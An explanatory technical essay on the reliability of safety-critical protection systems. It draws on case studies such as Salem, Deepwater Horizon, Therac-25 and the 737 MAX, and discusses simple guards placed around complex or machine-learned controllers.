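After Sizewell B was licensed, an official study group with members from the nuclear industry and universities examined the wider use of computers in safety-critical systems. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) sets out its conclusions. The group thought computers could make plants safer and noted their good record in critical jobs. But it found that the reliability anyone can demonstrate for software is "quite modest", and said that safety cases should not require more. It also rejected claims of extremely high reliability that depend on two different programs failing independently. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), a British guide for nuclear inspectors, treats one failure in 10,000 demands as the best reliability that can be claimed for a computer-based safety system.

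A simple second system helps a plant stay within that limit. Suppose the steam vessel's protection must fail on no more than one demand in 50,000. If the trip computer is the only protection, it needs a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.00002, which is five times lower than the guide allows. Demonstrating that pfd by testing would take about 230,000 simulated demands without a failure, or more than five months at one a minute.

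If a relay trip that misses one demand in 100 is added to a computer that misses one in 1,000, and the two fail independently, both miss the same demand once in 100,000. Allowing another one in 100,000 for causes that defeat both, such as a wrong pressure limit, brings the total to the required one in 50,000. Testing the computer to this lower standard takes three days instead of five months. Independence is still an assumption, but it is easier to defend for a computer and a set of relays than for two programs. An assessor who doubts it could instead use the bound for a channel that may be perfect.

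Darlington didn't get this benefit to the same degree, because both of its shutdown systems ran on software. The systems differed in programming language, hardware and method of stopping the reactor, which gave some protection against shared mistakes. But the regulator still had to be satisfied with both programs, and the reactor couldn't run at full power until the second inspection was complete.

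A hard-wired second system takes work to build, test and maintain, and it adds spurious trips. At Sizewell B it also does not cover the rarest faults, so only the software protects against those. British regulators still seem to think such a system is worth having. When the Office for Nuclear Regulation assessed the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design, it found significant shortfalls in how the developers had produced the main computer platform and accepted a programme of work to fix them. It judged that the hardware-based secondary system made the layers of protection different enough from one another.

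## How simple shutdown mechanisms have failed

An engineer can check the logic of the steam vessel's relay trip in a few minutes, but the trip might still fail one time in 100 when it's needed, because its contacts, springs and wires wear out. The trip rarely operates, so a broken part can go unnoticed for years.

### Broken without anyone knowing

Suppose the relay trip has two hidden dangerous failures per million hours of service, or one every 57 years. Its average probability of failure on demand is about λ*T*/2, where λ is the failure rate and *T* is the time between tests. With a test every year (8,760 hours), this is 0.0088. The vessel therefore has no working protection for about three days a year on average, without anyone knowing at the time.

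If nobody tests the trip for ten years, λ*T*/2 gives 0.088. This is slightly too high, because a trip that has already failed can't fail again. The exact chance that it has failed by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), and averaging this over the ten years gives 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/(λ*T*), or 0.083. The trip misses about one demand in 12, although its parts fail at the same rate as before. By the end of the tenth year, it has a 16 per cent chance of being broken.

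Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, use the same failure rate to calculate that yearly tests of one such device would take about 56 years to find a failure. A technician could test the vessel's trip for a whole career without finding anything wrong, and might reasonably wonder whether the test was worthwhile. A site with 25 of these devices would find a failure about every two years.

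The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that each test finds every failure, and that a repaired device is as good as new. Lundteigen (2007) describes a method from the oil and gas industry that adds a separate term for failures that tests don't reveal. If the yearly test misses a tenth of the relay trip's failures, and those failures stay hidden for ten years, the average pfd almost doubles, from 0.0088 to 0.017.

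### Three sensors and one cause

Now suppose the vessel has three sensors with this failure rate and two-out-of-three voting. The chance that both sensors in a given pair have failed by time *t* is about (λ*t*)², and there are three possible pairs, so the total is about 3(λ*t*)². The average over the test interval is (λ*T*)², or 0.0003 with yearly tests.

Putting the average of 0.0088 into the voting formula 3*p*² would give only 0.0002. That is too low because when a technician tests all three sensors on the same day, each sensor's chance of being broken peaks at the same time, just before the next test.

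Both figures assume independent failures. Engineers often allow for shared causes with a *beta factor*, β, the fraction of each sensor's failures that disable all the sensors together. The shared failures act like one extra component whose failure disables the whole group, so they add βλ*T*/2 to the pfd.

| Share of failures with a common cause | From independent failures | From shared failures | Total pfd | Improvement on a single sensor |
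|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.0003 | 29 times |
| 5% | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.0007 | 12 times |
| 15% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 | 0.0015 | 6 times |

Even at 5 per cent, shared failures contribute more than independent ones. A fourth sensor would reduce the independent part to about five in a million but leave the shared part unchanged. Monthly tests would cut the shared part to a twelfth, so a plant with three sensors probably gains more from testing them often than from adding another.

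The 15 per cent in the last row comes from operating plants. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations for *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015). They recommend beta factors of 11 to 20 per cent, depending on the equipment, with 15 per cent for pressure sensors and similar instruments. An industry handbook gave 5 to 7 per cent. The installations differed a lot, and some had no shared failures for certain equipment, so a well-run plant may do better than these averages. But many earlier calculations for redundant systems were probably too optimistic.

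### Salem

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, the current that held up the control rods passed through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods. On 22 February 1983, Salem's first reactor was starting up, at 20 per cent power, when the water in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later.

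According to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, investigators concentrated on the manual trip and missed that the automatic trip had failed. Staff restarted the reactor, and on 25 February both breakers failed again, at 12 per cent power. This time operators took 25 seconds to trip the reactor. Staff discovered the first failure only on 26 February, when questions from NRC inspectors led them to reread a computer printout.

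The sensors and the logic had worked both times, but the breakers that carry out the trip had not. Each breaker had two coils that could open it. The *undervoltage coil* carried current all the time, and losing that current was supposed to release a latch and open the breaker. The *shunt coil* opened the breaker when it received current. The automatic signal used only the undervoltage coil, while the operators' switch used both.

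The latches on the undervoltage coils had jammed in both breakers, so the fail-safe device stuck while the shunt coil, which needed power to trip the breaker, worked. The undervoltage coil was fail-safe against a broken wire or a dead supply, but not against friction. In Houston (1983), *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, an NRC manager suggests that the constant current required by the fail-safe design may have made these coils less reliable by heating them. He adds that the shunt coil had a somewhat simpler mechanism, and that undervoltage coils had caused more than 70 per cent of the known failures of reactor trip breakers.

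Verifying the logic would have found nothing wrong. Testing was more likely to find the fault, and Salem's staff did test each breaker every two months. But a draft NRC report filed with Houston's memo found that nobody had done preventive maintenance on the breakers since their installation. NRC records show that an undervoltage coil jammed on Salem's second reactor in August 1982, and another did in January 1983. Staff then cleaned and lubricated the first reactor's coils under the supervision of a manufacturer's representative, but they did not follow the manufacturer's latest instructions, and the breakers stuck the following month.

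The draft report lists dirt, wear and corrosion from the January lubrication as possible causes. It also lists operating the breakers more often than their designers intended, so testing may have contributed to the wear. The formula λ*T*/2 accounts for none of these causes because it assumes that old parts fail no more often than new ones, that repairs work, and that tests do no harm.

Houston used two versions of the formula to estimate how often Salem should test its breakers to achieve a probability of failure on demand of 0.00003. The first treated the pair as a single system, which had failed once in 250 years of operation across similar US reactors, and gave a test interval of 6 days. The second treated the breakers as independent, with 21 individual failures in 220 years of operation, and gave an interval of 35 days. He warned that both models might be grossly oversimplified. The first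 model seems closer to what happened at Salem, since both breakers stuck on both occasions.

The NRC later estimated that each event had about a 1 in 430 chance of leading to core damage. The estimate assumes a 1 in 10 chance that operators would not trip the reactor by hand, the same figure HSE uses for a person in a well-designed system.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. The rig had a *blowout preventer* on the seabed, a stack of valves and clamps for sealing the well. Its last resort was the *blind shear ram*, a pair of blades that slide in from opposite sides, cut the drill pipe and close the hole. An automatic "deadman" function was meant to close the blades if the rig's electrical power, communications and hydraulic pressure all failed, as they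 probably did in the explosion.

Loss of signals therefore triggered the deadman, much as it triggers a fail-safe trip, but the deadman then needed batteries and stored pressure to act. Unlike a car's airbag, which also needs power, the deadman had no regular self-checks or warning lamp. A 2003 study for the US offshore regulator had pointed out that if such a system's batteries or electronics failed, the first sign would be that it didn't work when needed.

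The designers had relied on redundancy instead. The preventer had two control pods, blue and yellow, with two computers in each, and any one of the four computers should have been able to fire the blades. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) describes what investigators found in the pods:

- In the blue pod, faulty wiring gave a false indication that power and communications from the rig had failed. The pod's main battery ran down while it waited for the hydraulic pressure to go too, and was flat before the accident.
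- In the yellow pod, the valve that fires the blades had two coils, either of which could open it. Someone had wired them so that they pulled against each other when both were on. But one of the pod's smaller batteries had probably died as well, so only one coil received current, and the valve opened.

If this is right, the deadman worked only because one fault cancelled another, and a fresh battery might have prevented it from firing.

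The blades still did not seal the well. The drill pipe had buckled and lay off-centre, partly outside the cutting edges, so the ram squeezed and punctured the pipe instead of cutting through it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks the pipe buckled because the crew had stopped the flow a few minutes earlier by closing a different ram around the outside of the pipe. This would have created a large pressure difference between the inside and outside of the pipe, bending it.

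Other investigators have proposed different sequences, and the Board acknowledges it cannot rule all of them out. For example, the blades may not have moved until 22 April, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered them. In either case, the pipe was off-centre, and the blades were not designed to cut it in that position. The well flowed for 87 days, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling report says*.

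As at Salem, the decisive failure came in carrying out the trip. The design was not fail-safe for a bent pipe, since a ram that jams halfway leaves the well open. Verifying the logic would not have helped with the jam or the wiring, because a proof about the design can't show that someone assembled a particular valve incorrectly.

Validation might have helped by establishing what the blades could cut. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that, except on the day of the accident, the rig had always drilled with pipe thicker than the manufacturer's guidance allowed for this ram. The ram had cut such pipe once, in 2003, but one success is little evidence of reliability. Crews don't regularly practise cutting pipe, because it can damage the blades.

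### Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, killing at least three. The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays, which it made by aiming a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. The danger was that this stronger beam could reach a patient without the target in place.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had built the earlier Therac-20 with separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the parts were in the wrong positions. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. In 1993, Clark Turner and Nancy Leveson, one of the researchers behind the experiment with 27 programs, published the standard account of the accidents, which describes two programming faults.

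One software fault caused overdoses at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, part of the program could miss the correction, leaving the machine set partly for each treatment. The second fault was behind an overdose in Yakima, Washington. The program skipped a check of the machine's position whenever a counter was at zero. The counter could hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. An operator who pressed a button at that instant could start the beam without the check.

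The Therac-20's software also contained the Tyler fault. When the fault occurred there, the interlocks blew a fuse. The blown fuses were a nuisance for the staff but did no harm, and nobody traced them to the software until after the Therac-25 accidents.

On the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, the part that decides when to shut down failed. One program both ran the treatment and guarded against mistakes in it, so a single fault could create a danger and disable the protection against it. Detection also failed in Tyler, Texas, where the beam overloaded the radiation sensors and the display showed too low a dose. Operators had become used to frequent fault messages and could continue treatment by pressing a key.

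The Therac-25 was not fail-safe for programming errors, which AECL had excluded from its 1983 safety analysis. AECL assumed, correctly, that software doesn't wear out, but a programming fault is present from the first day. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that the average probability of failure on demand is mainly a measure for hardware, which people test and repair. For software, it considers a model in which the chance of failure is the same on every demand. Repeating the same test every year would not have made the Therac-25 safer, because a program that passed once would normally pass again.

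Verifying the logic would probably have found the faults here, unlike at Salem or on the Deepwater Horizon. An engineer trying to prove that the beam never starts without a position check would have had to consider what happens when the counter reaches zero. The Tyler fault would have been harder to find, because it depended on the timing of several routines that shared memory. A switch on the target, wired to cut off the beam, would have made most of that proof unnecessary.

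Switches also fail. After a Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL blamed a position switch, rearranged the switches and claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer, but the software faults remained. The Therac-25 is poor evidence against simple mechanisms, though, because AECL had removed them.

### Testing the whole chain

A useful test of the steam vessel's trip would apply real pressure to the sensor and check that the heater goes off. A test button that only lights a lamp on the control panel would miss a blocked pipe to the sensor or a welded contactor at the heater.

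A test of the whole chain can still miss failures if the system has redundant parts. With two-out-of-three voting, the vessel would pass even if one sensor had been dead for years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board criticizes the tests the industry adopted after 2010 for this reason. A crew that cut off power and hydraulic pressure to a blowout preventer would see the blades close whether four of the preventer's computers were working or only one. The manufacturer's factory test is better because it runs each computer separately, and cuts the power first in one test and the hydraulic pressure first in another. The blue pod and the yellow pod's valve would both have failed it. In 2014 the industry's main standard still did not require crews to test each computer separately.

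After Salem, the NRC required plants to test each way of opening the breakers separately, and to show that safety equipment worked after maintenance before returning it to service. The NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* sets out these changes. ATWS is the industry's term for a reactor's failure to shut down when it should.

### Keeping track of bypasses

Testing or repairing a protection system often means disconnecting part of it while the machine keeps running. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example with two channels, either of which can trip the machine. Each has one hidden dangerous failure per million hours, and technicians test both once a year. Hidden failures give the pair a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 0.00003. If technicians disconnect both channels for a month whenever one needs repair, the pfd rises by about 0.0015, more than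 50 times the contribution from hidden failures. Leaving the working channel connected avoids nearly all of this increase, and stopping the machine during the repair avoids all of it.

At Salem, technicians testing one breaker put a bypass breaker into service so that the test would not shut the reactor down. Houston noted that the bypass breaker and the remaining trip breaker then both took their signals from the same half of the logic, so one fault there could prevent an automatic trip. Someone might also forget to restore the normal arrangement. The plant's owner had proposed testing the shunt coils every week, but Houston thought this could do more harm than good and recommended testing them every 30 days.

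A plant can control this risk by recording each bypass, limiting how long it lasts and having a second person confirm its removal. Bypasses that people use out of habit are harder to control. Therac-25 operators could press a key to continue after a fault message. The key was a normal part of the machine, so using it did not feel like overriding a safety system.

### Different mechanisms for the same job

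The NRC also required plants with breakers like Salem's to send the automatic trip signal to the shunt coil as well as the undervoltage coil. In *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram*, its staff went further and recommended a rule requiring design improvements in shutdown systems, or in equipment for limiting the damage if a reactor failed to shut down.

At an NRC meeting, a reviewer named W. Kerr asked how adding a different kind of shutdown system would fix the problem if poor maintenance and poor management had caused the failure. It was a good question, since the same staff would presumably maintain the new equipment. But Salem's shunt coils were in the same neglected breakers, and they worked both times. Sending them the automatic signal would probably have tripped the reactor on both days, even though it would not have improved the maintenance.

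The two control pods on the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer had the same design and maintenance, and both had wiring faults. They also controlled the same ram, the only set of blades that could both cut the pipe and seal the well. The ram jammed because the pipe was bent. Better pods would not have fixed that, and a second ram of the same type might well have jammed too.

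## Putting a simple guard around a capable controller

The steam vessel's trip can be simple because it only has to leave the heater cold. But if a protection system switches off the computer driving a car at speed, something else has to steer and brake. A backup controller can do this, and can be fairly simple if it only has to keep the car out of danger. Engineers can then use a main controller that is too complicated to verify and put a *guard* around it. The guard monitors the main controller and overrides it when it is about to break a limit.

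The computer scientist Lui Sha called this approach "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha (2001) proposes relying on one simple part to make software robust, and questions the common belief that building software in several different ways makes it more robust. In his design, the *Simplex architecture*, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a simple, verified one stands by. A switch transfers control to the simple controller while the machine can still recover.

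### Checking the result instead of the program

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with the task of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have verified bubble sort, a slow method, and also have a much faster program that they can't verify. They run the fast program first, but allow it only to rearrange the items, so it can't lose or alter any. A short piece of code then checks whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, they use bubble sort instead.

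For a list of a million items, the check needs about a million comparisons, while bubble sort can need 500 billion. The user always gets a correct list, and gets it quickly whenever the fast program works. This is true for any fast program, and Sha notes that a person could take its place.

Commands to a machine are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a particular steering command is correct. Sha's switch therefore checks only where a command would take the machine. It blocks any command that might lead to a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover, and lets all others through. Such a guard can prevent a crash, but not a bad route or wasted fuel.

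Besides verifying the simple controller, engineers must show that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller or the switch, and that the simple controller always runs in time. Sha and his colleagues were working on putting the simple controller on its own chip, so that a fault in the operating system could not affect it.

The unverified part of a system can also be a person. After surgery, some patients control a pump that gives them morphine when they press a button. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button. For example, the button might do nothing for ten minutes after each dose.

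### The recoverable region

A machine has limits that it must not break, such as a maximum engine speed. The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the simple controller, taking over immediately, would keep the machine within its limits and return it to normal operation. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's article, points out that the switch to the simple controller must happen before the machine reaches a limit, just as a driver must brake well before a wall to avoid hitting it.

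Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Its simple controller can only brake, which slows the car by 5 m/s every second after a delay of half a second. The car covers 10 × 0.5 = 5 m before it starts to slow down, and another 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m before it stops. For a speed *v*, a delay *τ* and a braking rate *a*:

stopping distance = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The recoverable region contains every combination of speed and distance in which the wall is farther away than the distance the car needs to stop. At 10 m/s, the guard has to act before the car is within 15 m of the wall. If the guard checks ten times a second, the car can travel 1 m between checks, so the guard should act at 16 m.

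| Speed | Distance covered during the delay | Distance covered while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 15 m | 90 m | 105 m |

These figures assume that the car holds its speed during the delay. If a jammed accelerator is adding 3 m/s every second, the car will reach 11.5 m/s before the brakes respond and need about 18.6 m to stop. Designers therefore have to allow for the worst thing the main controller could do before the guard takes effect.

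The boundary is harder to calculate for a machine with more variables, such as a rod that a motor keeps balanced upright. A rod leaning slightly to the right is in much more danger if it is falling than if it is swinging back. According to Foo, Sha's method uses a *Lyapunov function*, a formula that gives each state a number. This number falls as long as the simple controller is in charge. If the rod's angle is *θ* and its speed of rotation is *ω*, the formula might be *Aθ*² + *Bθω* + *Cω*². Since the number can only fall, if it starts below some value, it stays below it. Engineers choose the largest value for which every state below it is within the machine's limits. For the rod, those states form an ellipse on a graph of angle against speed.

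Sha's group built such a rod and let people replace its control software over the internet. Users could deliberately include faults, and the simple controller would take over before the rod fell.

The ellipse usually leaves out some states from which the simple controller could recover, so the switch sometimes hands over control needlessly. For some machines, engineers can't calculate the region at all. Foo mentions chemical plants, which often have no precise mathematical model, so engineers may have to find the boundary by experiment.

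The switch also depends on accurate information about the machine's state. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes a laboratory where model cars that relied on a camera to locate them sometimes collided. She applied Sha's design to the camera system, which then reported the cars correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. It also reported the uncertainty in each car's position, so that other software could stop a car when the uncertainty was too high.

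### One simple core or several versions

Sha supports his design with a model of software reliability. Foo lists its three assumptions: complexity causes faults, extra effort makes a program more reliable but with diminishing returns, and budgets are limited. The model gives the chance that a program runs for a time *t* without failing as:

*R* = e^(−*kCt*/*E*)

*C* is the program's complexity, *E* is the effort put into it, and *k* is a constant. If *k*, *C* and *t* are all 1, a program that gets 10 units of effort has a 9.5 per cent chance of failing. If the same 10 units are split equally among three versions, each has a 26 per cent chance of failing. Even if they fail independently, a majority vote among them fails 16.7 per cent of the time.

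| How 10 units of effort are spent | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| One version | 9.5% |
| Three versions that vote | 16.7% |
| Three versions tried in turn, with a perfect check on each result | 1.7% |
| One complex version and one a fifth as complex, with the same perfect check | 0.7% |

Foo reports that a single version is nearly always more reliable than three voting versions, but the formula doesn't quite support this. With 100 units of effort, one version fails 1 per cent of the time and three voting versions fail only 0.26 per cent. Voting becomes more reliable at about 22 units, where a single version still fails more than 4 per cent of the time. Safety systems need to be much more reliable than that, so voting would be the better choice for them if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did not fail independently, and that is a better argument against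 relying on voting than the model is.

The last row of the table supports Sha's preference for a simple core, but the result depends on how many of the complex version's failures the check catches. If it catches only nine in ten, the chance of failure rises from 0.7 to 2.5 per cent. The percentages only illustrate the argument, because the formula is a convenient one that fits the three assumptions.

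Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777 airliner. Its normal flight-control software is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. A secondary controller uses control rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Sha says the normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

Sha calls the 747 rules simple because engineers already understood them well, though they might not look simple to a newcomer. He measures *residual* complexity, the number of cases engineers still have to check. This is reasonable as long as the new machine is similar enough to the old one. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 because software that had worked on Ariane 4 couldn't handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed.

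### What a simple guard costs

If the car's brakes work only half as well on a wet road, it needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s. A guard that can't tell whether the road is wet always has to act at 25 m, which is 10 m too early on a dry road. A sensor for wet roads would mostly solve this, but somebody has to verify it and decide what the guard should do when the sensor fails.

A simple guard also has few ways to respond. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car whose main controller recognises an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The simple guard detects only an obstruction, so it brakes hard. If another car is close behind, this could cause the kind of accident the guard is meant to prevent.

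The main controller therefore has to drive without setting off the guard. Suppose it could safely approach a parked van at 10 m/s and steer around it from 12 m away. A guard set for a dry road would brake at 15 m, so the controller has to steer earlier or slow down to about 8.7 m/s. If the guard is set for a wet road, the car has to slow to 6.6 m/s. The guard reduces the car's performance in this way even on days when it never acts.

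Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers have to design the main controller and its guard together. This is awkward, because part of the case for a guard is that it differs from the main controller and probably won't share its mistakes.

### A guard that pilots would leave switched on

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Air Force Magazine reports that such crashes caused 75 per cent of pilot deaths in the F-16. Engineers had fitted the aircraft with six warning systems over the years, but the accident rate had not changed.

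A warning can't help an unconscious pilot. It also has to come early enough for a pilot to react, so it often sounds when the pilot already has the situation under control. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) found in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that pilots quickly learned to ignore such warnings or turned the systems off.

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) lists the system's three main requirements in order of priority: it must not cause an accident, must not stop the pilot from carrying out the mission, and must prevent collisions with the ground. The system stays inactive if preventing a collision would conflict with either of the first two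 requirements.

Auto GCAS continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a digital map of the ground ahead and takes control if the path would hit the ground. It works much like the guard on the car, with a pull-up in place of braking. For example, an F-16 diving at 30 degrees at 200 m/s with its wings level loses 100 m of height every second. It needs about 135 m to pull out at 5 g, ignoring the time the force takes to build up. To act half a second before the last possible moment, the system has to start the pull-up about 185 m above the ground.

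The designers chose the timing by having pilots fly towards the ground in many different ways. Air Force Magazine reports that the pilots didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so the designers set the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of "available reaction time" left. This presumably means how long a pull-up could still work, since nothing could save an aircraft a quarter of a second from the ground. A Lockheed Martin test pilot instead told Aviation Today (2018) that 1.5 seconds was the last point at which an alert pilot could prevent a crash. On either account, an alert pilot would normally have pulled up before the system acted.

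The system also turns itself off if it can't verify its information. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that such a guard should do nothing if it can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, because it might otherwise fly the aircraft into the ground. Like an airbag, it has to be inactive after a failure because acting at the wrong time is dangerous. The pilot then has the same protection as without the guard.

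Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the collision-avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The lower count is probably older. Both organisations helped develop the system and may count saves generously, but a low-altitude recovery with an unconscious pilot is fairly easy to recognise as a save.

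Auto GCAS needs satellite navigation, a map and a prediction of the aircraft's path, so it is much more complicated than a rule such as "pull up below 300 m". That rule would interfere with low flying and might still act too late in a steep dive. Even so, the F-22 programme kept the automatic pull-up but replaced the map with a preset altitude. The designers of the F-16 system gave up some simplicity so that it could wait longer before acting, and they needed more assurance as a result. They had to build the part that moves the controls to the strictest flight standards, and they added software to check the rest of the system for faults.

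A guard that works well on one machine may be a nuisance on another. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, tested a version of the system for light aircraft. It prevented a crash in 98.45 per cent of more than 60,000 simulated emergencies. On records of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened needlessly in 34 per cent, mostly near airports, because aircraft have to fly towards the ground to land and the system's rules for ignoring runways didn't always work. A light-aircraft pilot might have to put up with these interventions for a whole career without ever needing the system.

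Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, argue that researchers still haven't paid enough attention to needless interventions. Their design uses a *control barrier function*, which measures the margin between the aircraft and danger and limits how fast that margin can shrink. For the car, the margin is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. Suppose the guard lets the margin shrink by no more than half its current size per second. A car travelling at a steady 10 m/s uses up its margin at 10 m/s, so the guard would begin to slow it when the margin was 20 m, or 35 m from the wall. This is much earlier than a guard that acts only at 15 m, but it could slow the car gently. Altunkaya and Ozkol vary their limit with flight conditions so that it doesn't restrict the pilot when there is no danger.

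### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic override called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor in use read far too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

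MCAS followed a fairly simple rule compared with Auto GCAS, and engineers could have verified that it obeyed the rule and still missed the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby count MCAS among *system failures*, in which parts can meet their own requirements but interact and cause an accident. Sometimes one faulty part starts the sequence, as the sensor did here.

A false signal from one sensor on the steam vessel leaves the factory without steam for a morning, but on the 737 MAX it could push an aircraft that was flying normally towards the ground. A lowered nose isn't a safe state, because it helps only if the nose really is too high. An override like this needs at least as much protection against acting wrongly as against failing to act.

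Boeing's revised MCAS compares readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if they differ too much. It acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and its strength is limited so that the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The F-16's designers started with similar priorities, although their system is much more complicated.

### Guards for machine learning

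Sha's complex controller can be almost anything, including a neural network that nobody understands in detail, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting guards around machine-learned components. They point out that ASTM's standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, also endorses the approach. Aviation engineers often call it *run-time assurance* because the guard checks that the machine is safe in the situations it meets, instead of engineers proving in advance that it is safe in all of them.

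A guard needs information about what is around the machine and how those things will move. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first the *local model* and the second the *domain model*. In the example of the car and the wall, the local model gives the car's speed and its distance from the wall, and the domain model is the formula for stopping distance. Engineers can usually write the domain model by hand, but the local model is often much harder to provide.

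An *assuredly guarded* system has a guard that uses no machine learning for either model. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a boundary (a *geofence*). Suppose it flies straight towards the boundary at 30 m/s and can turn in a circle with a radius of 92 m. If the guard takes a second to start the turn, it has to act about 122 m from the boundary, or a little earlier with a tailwind. The guard needs only the aircraft's position, speed and direction, which ordinary navigation equipment provides. The learned controller that flies the aircraft within the boundary can be arbitrarily complicated. But the guard protects only people outside the boundary, so the area inside has to be somewhere an aircraft can crash without hurting anyone.

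An *unassuredly guarded* system has a guard that depends on machine learning. Self-driving cars are the standard example, since the formula for stopping is useless if the guard fails to recognize a pedestrian in the road. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. The car was travelling at about 19 m/s and was more than 100 m away when it first detected her. With the brakes in the table's example, it would have needed less than 50 m to stop. A guard using the same local model would have had enough time to stop the car, but would have been relying on wrong information about the woman.

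Some self-driving cars have a guard that brakes automatically and uses no machine learning. It can deal with an obstacle straight ahead, but there are many other kinds of accident. A US study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. When the American Automobile Association tested existing emergency braking systems, they helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against cars crossing from the side at junctions. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an argument for simple guards, which is that the exact cause may not matter in the last second because a car can only brake or swerve. But the guard still has to detect the danger and choose correctly between braking and swerving.

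They suggest adding a layer between the main controller and the simple guard. This middle layer could use its own machine-learned perception and treat every unknown object as something to avoid. If it saw the cardboard box, it might change lanes early, before the simple guard had to brake. If the main controller alone would trigger the guard once every 1,000 hours, and the middle layer prevented nine in ten of these events, the guard would act once every 10,000 hours. The middle layer wouldn't need strong assurance, because its mistakes would mostly cause more hard braking. The simple guard would still have to handle every danger that got past the middle layer, including crossing traffic at junctions.

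Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. In slow traffic, the car might use radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it might look farther ahead with cameras that use no machine learning, and reduce its speed. This should make the interventions less crude, but it requires a reliable way to detect which conditions the car is in, which they say only seems feasible.

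### Assuring the learned component itself

Other researchers aim to make the learned component trustworthy enough to need much less guarding. They might do this through careful training, restrictions on what the component can do, and automated checks of its behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the *trustworthiness perspective*. They acknowledge several of its advantages, but probably don't make the strongest case for it because they favour guards.

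A guard for a car in a city needs to recognise pedestrians. If that requires machine-learned perception, somebody still has to assure a learned component, but in the guard instead of the main controller. Better perception could also detect danger earlier and respond more gently than a simple guard. And every improvement in the main controller means that the guard has to act less often.

Several groups have proposed adapting ordinary safety engineering to machine learning. Engineers would write down the requirements and hazards, then collect enough good training data to cover them all. Bloomfield and Rushby object that nobody has a strong way to show that a network will work on examples similar to the ones it was trained on. The networks also need so much data that developers often have another AI system label it. Some methods can guarantee that a network is *robust*, meaning tiny changes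 to an image won't change its answer, but so far they work only on fairly simple systems. A robust network can still be consistently wrong, for example by always mistaking a certain kind of pedestrian for a shadow.

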